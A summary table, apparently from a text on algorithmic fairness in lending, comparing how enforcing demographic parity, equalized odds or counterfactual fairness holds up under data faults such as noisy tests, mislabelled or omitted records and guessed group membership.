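| Data fault | Enforcing demographic parity | Enforcing equalized odds | Enforcing counterfactual fairness | Section |
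|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail test noisier for group b (glitch model) | Equalized odds fails by 20 points; counterfactual fairness fails | Parity holds; counterfactual fairness fails, unless the group is hidden and the lender must hold a lottery | Both hold, because only a lottery complies | A pass-or-fail test that is noisier for one group |
| Scores noisier for group b | Equalized odds fails, with true positive rates of 55% and 41%; counterfactual fairness fails | Parity holds; counterfactual fairness fails | Both hold, because only a lottery complies | Noisy scores and where to set the bar |
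| Labels miss some qualified people in group b | Both can hold in reality, though the file shows unequal false positive rates | Both fail: group a gets 55 loans and group b gets 50 | Both hold in reality, though the file shows unequal false positive rates | When the outcome or the features are recorded wrongly |
| File omits qualified people in group b | Both fail, because the lender corrects a gap that exists only in the file | Both can hold | Both hold in reality, though the file shows unequal selection rates | Which account of the data makes the criteria agree |
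| File omits people in group b who passed | Both fail, for the same reason | Both fail, for the same reason | Both hold in reality, though the file shows neither holding | Which account of the data makes the criteria agree |
| Group membership is a guess | Neither is assured, and even the real selection rates can differ by 20 points | With the uneven test, parity holds and counterfactual fairness fails; the real error rates still differ by 11 points | In the car insurance example, both fail, because 40% of the group's effect remains | When group membership is itself a guess |
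| Causal model uncertain (uneven test) | Equalized odds fails by 20 points; counterfactual fairness holds under the budget model and fails under the glitch model | Parity holds; counterfactual fairness fails under both models | Both hold under the glitch model; under the budget model, accepting everyone who passes meets parity but not equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness when the background must be guessed |
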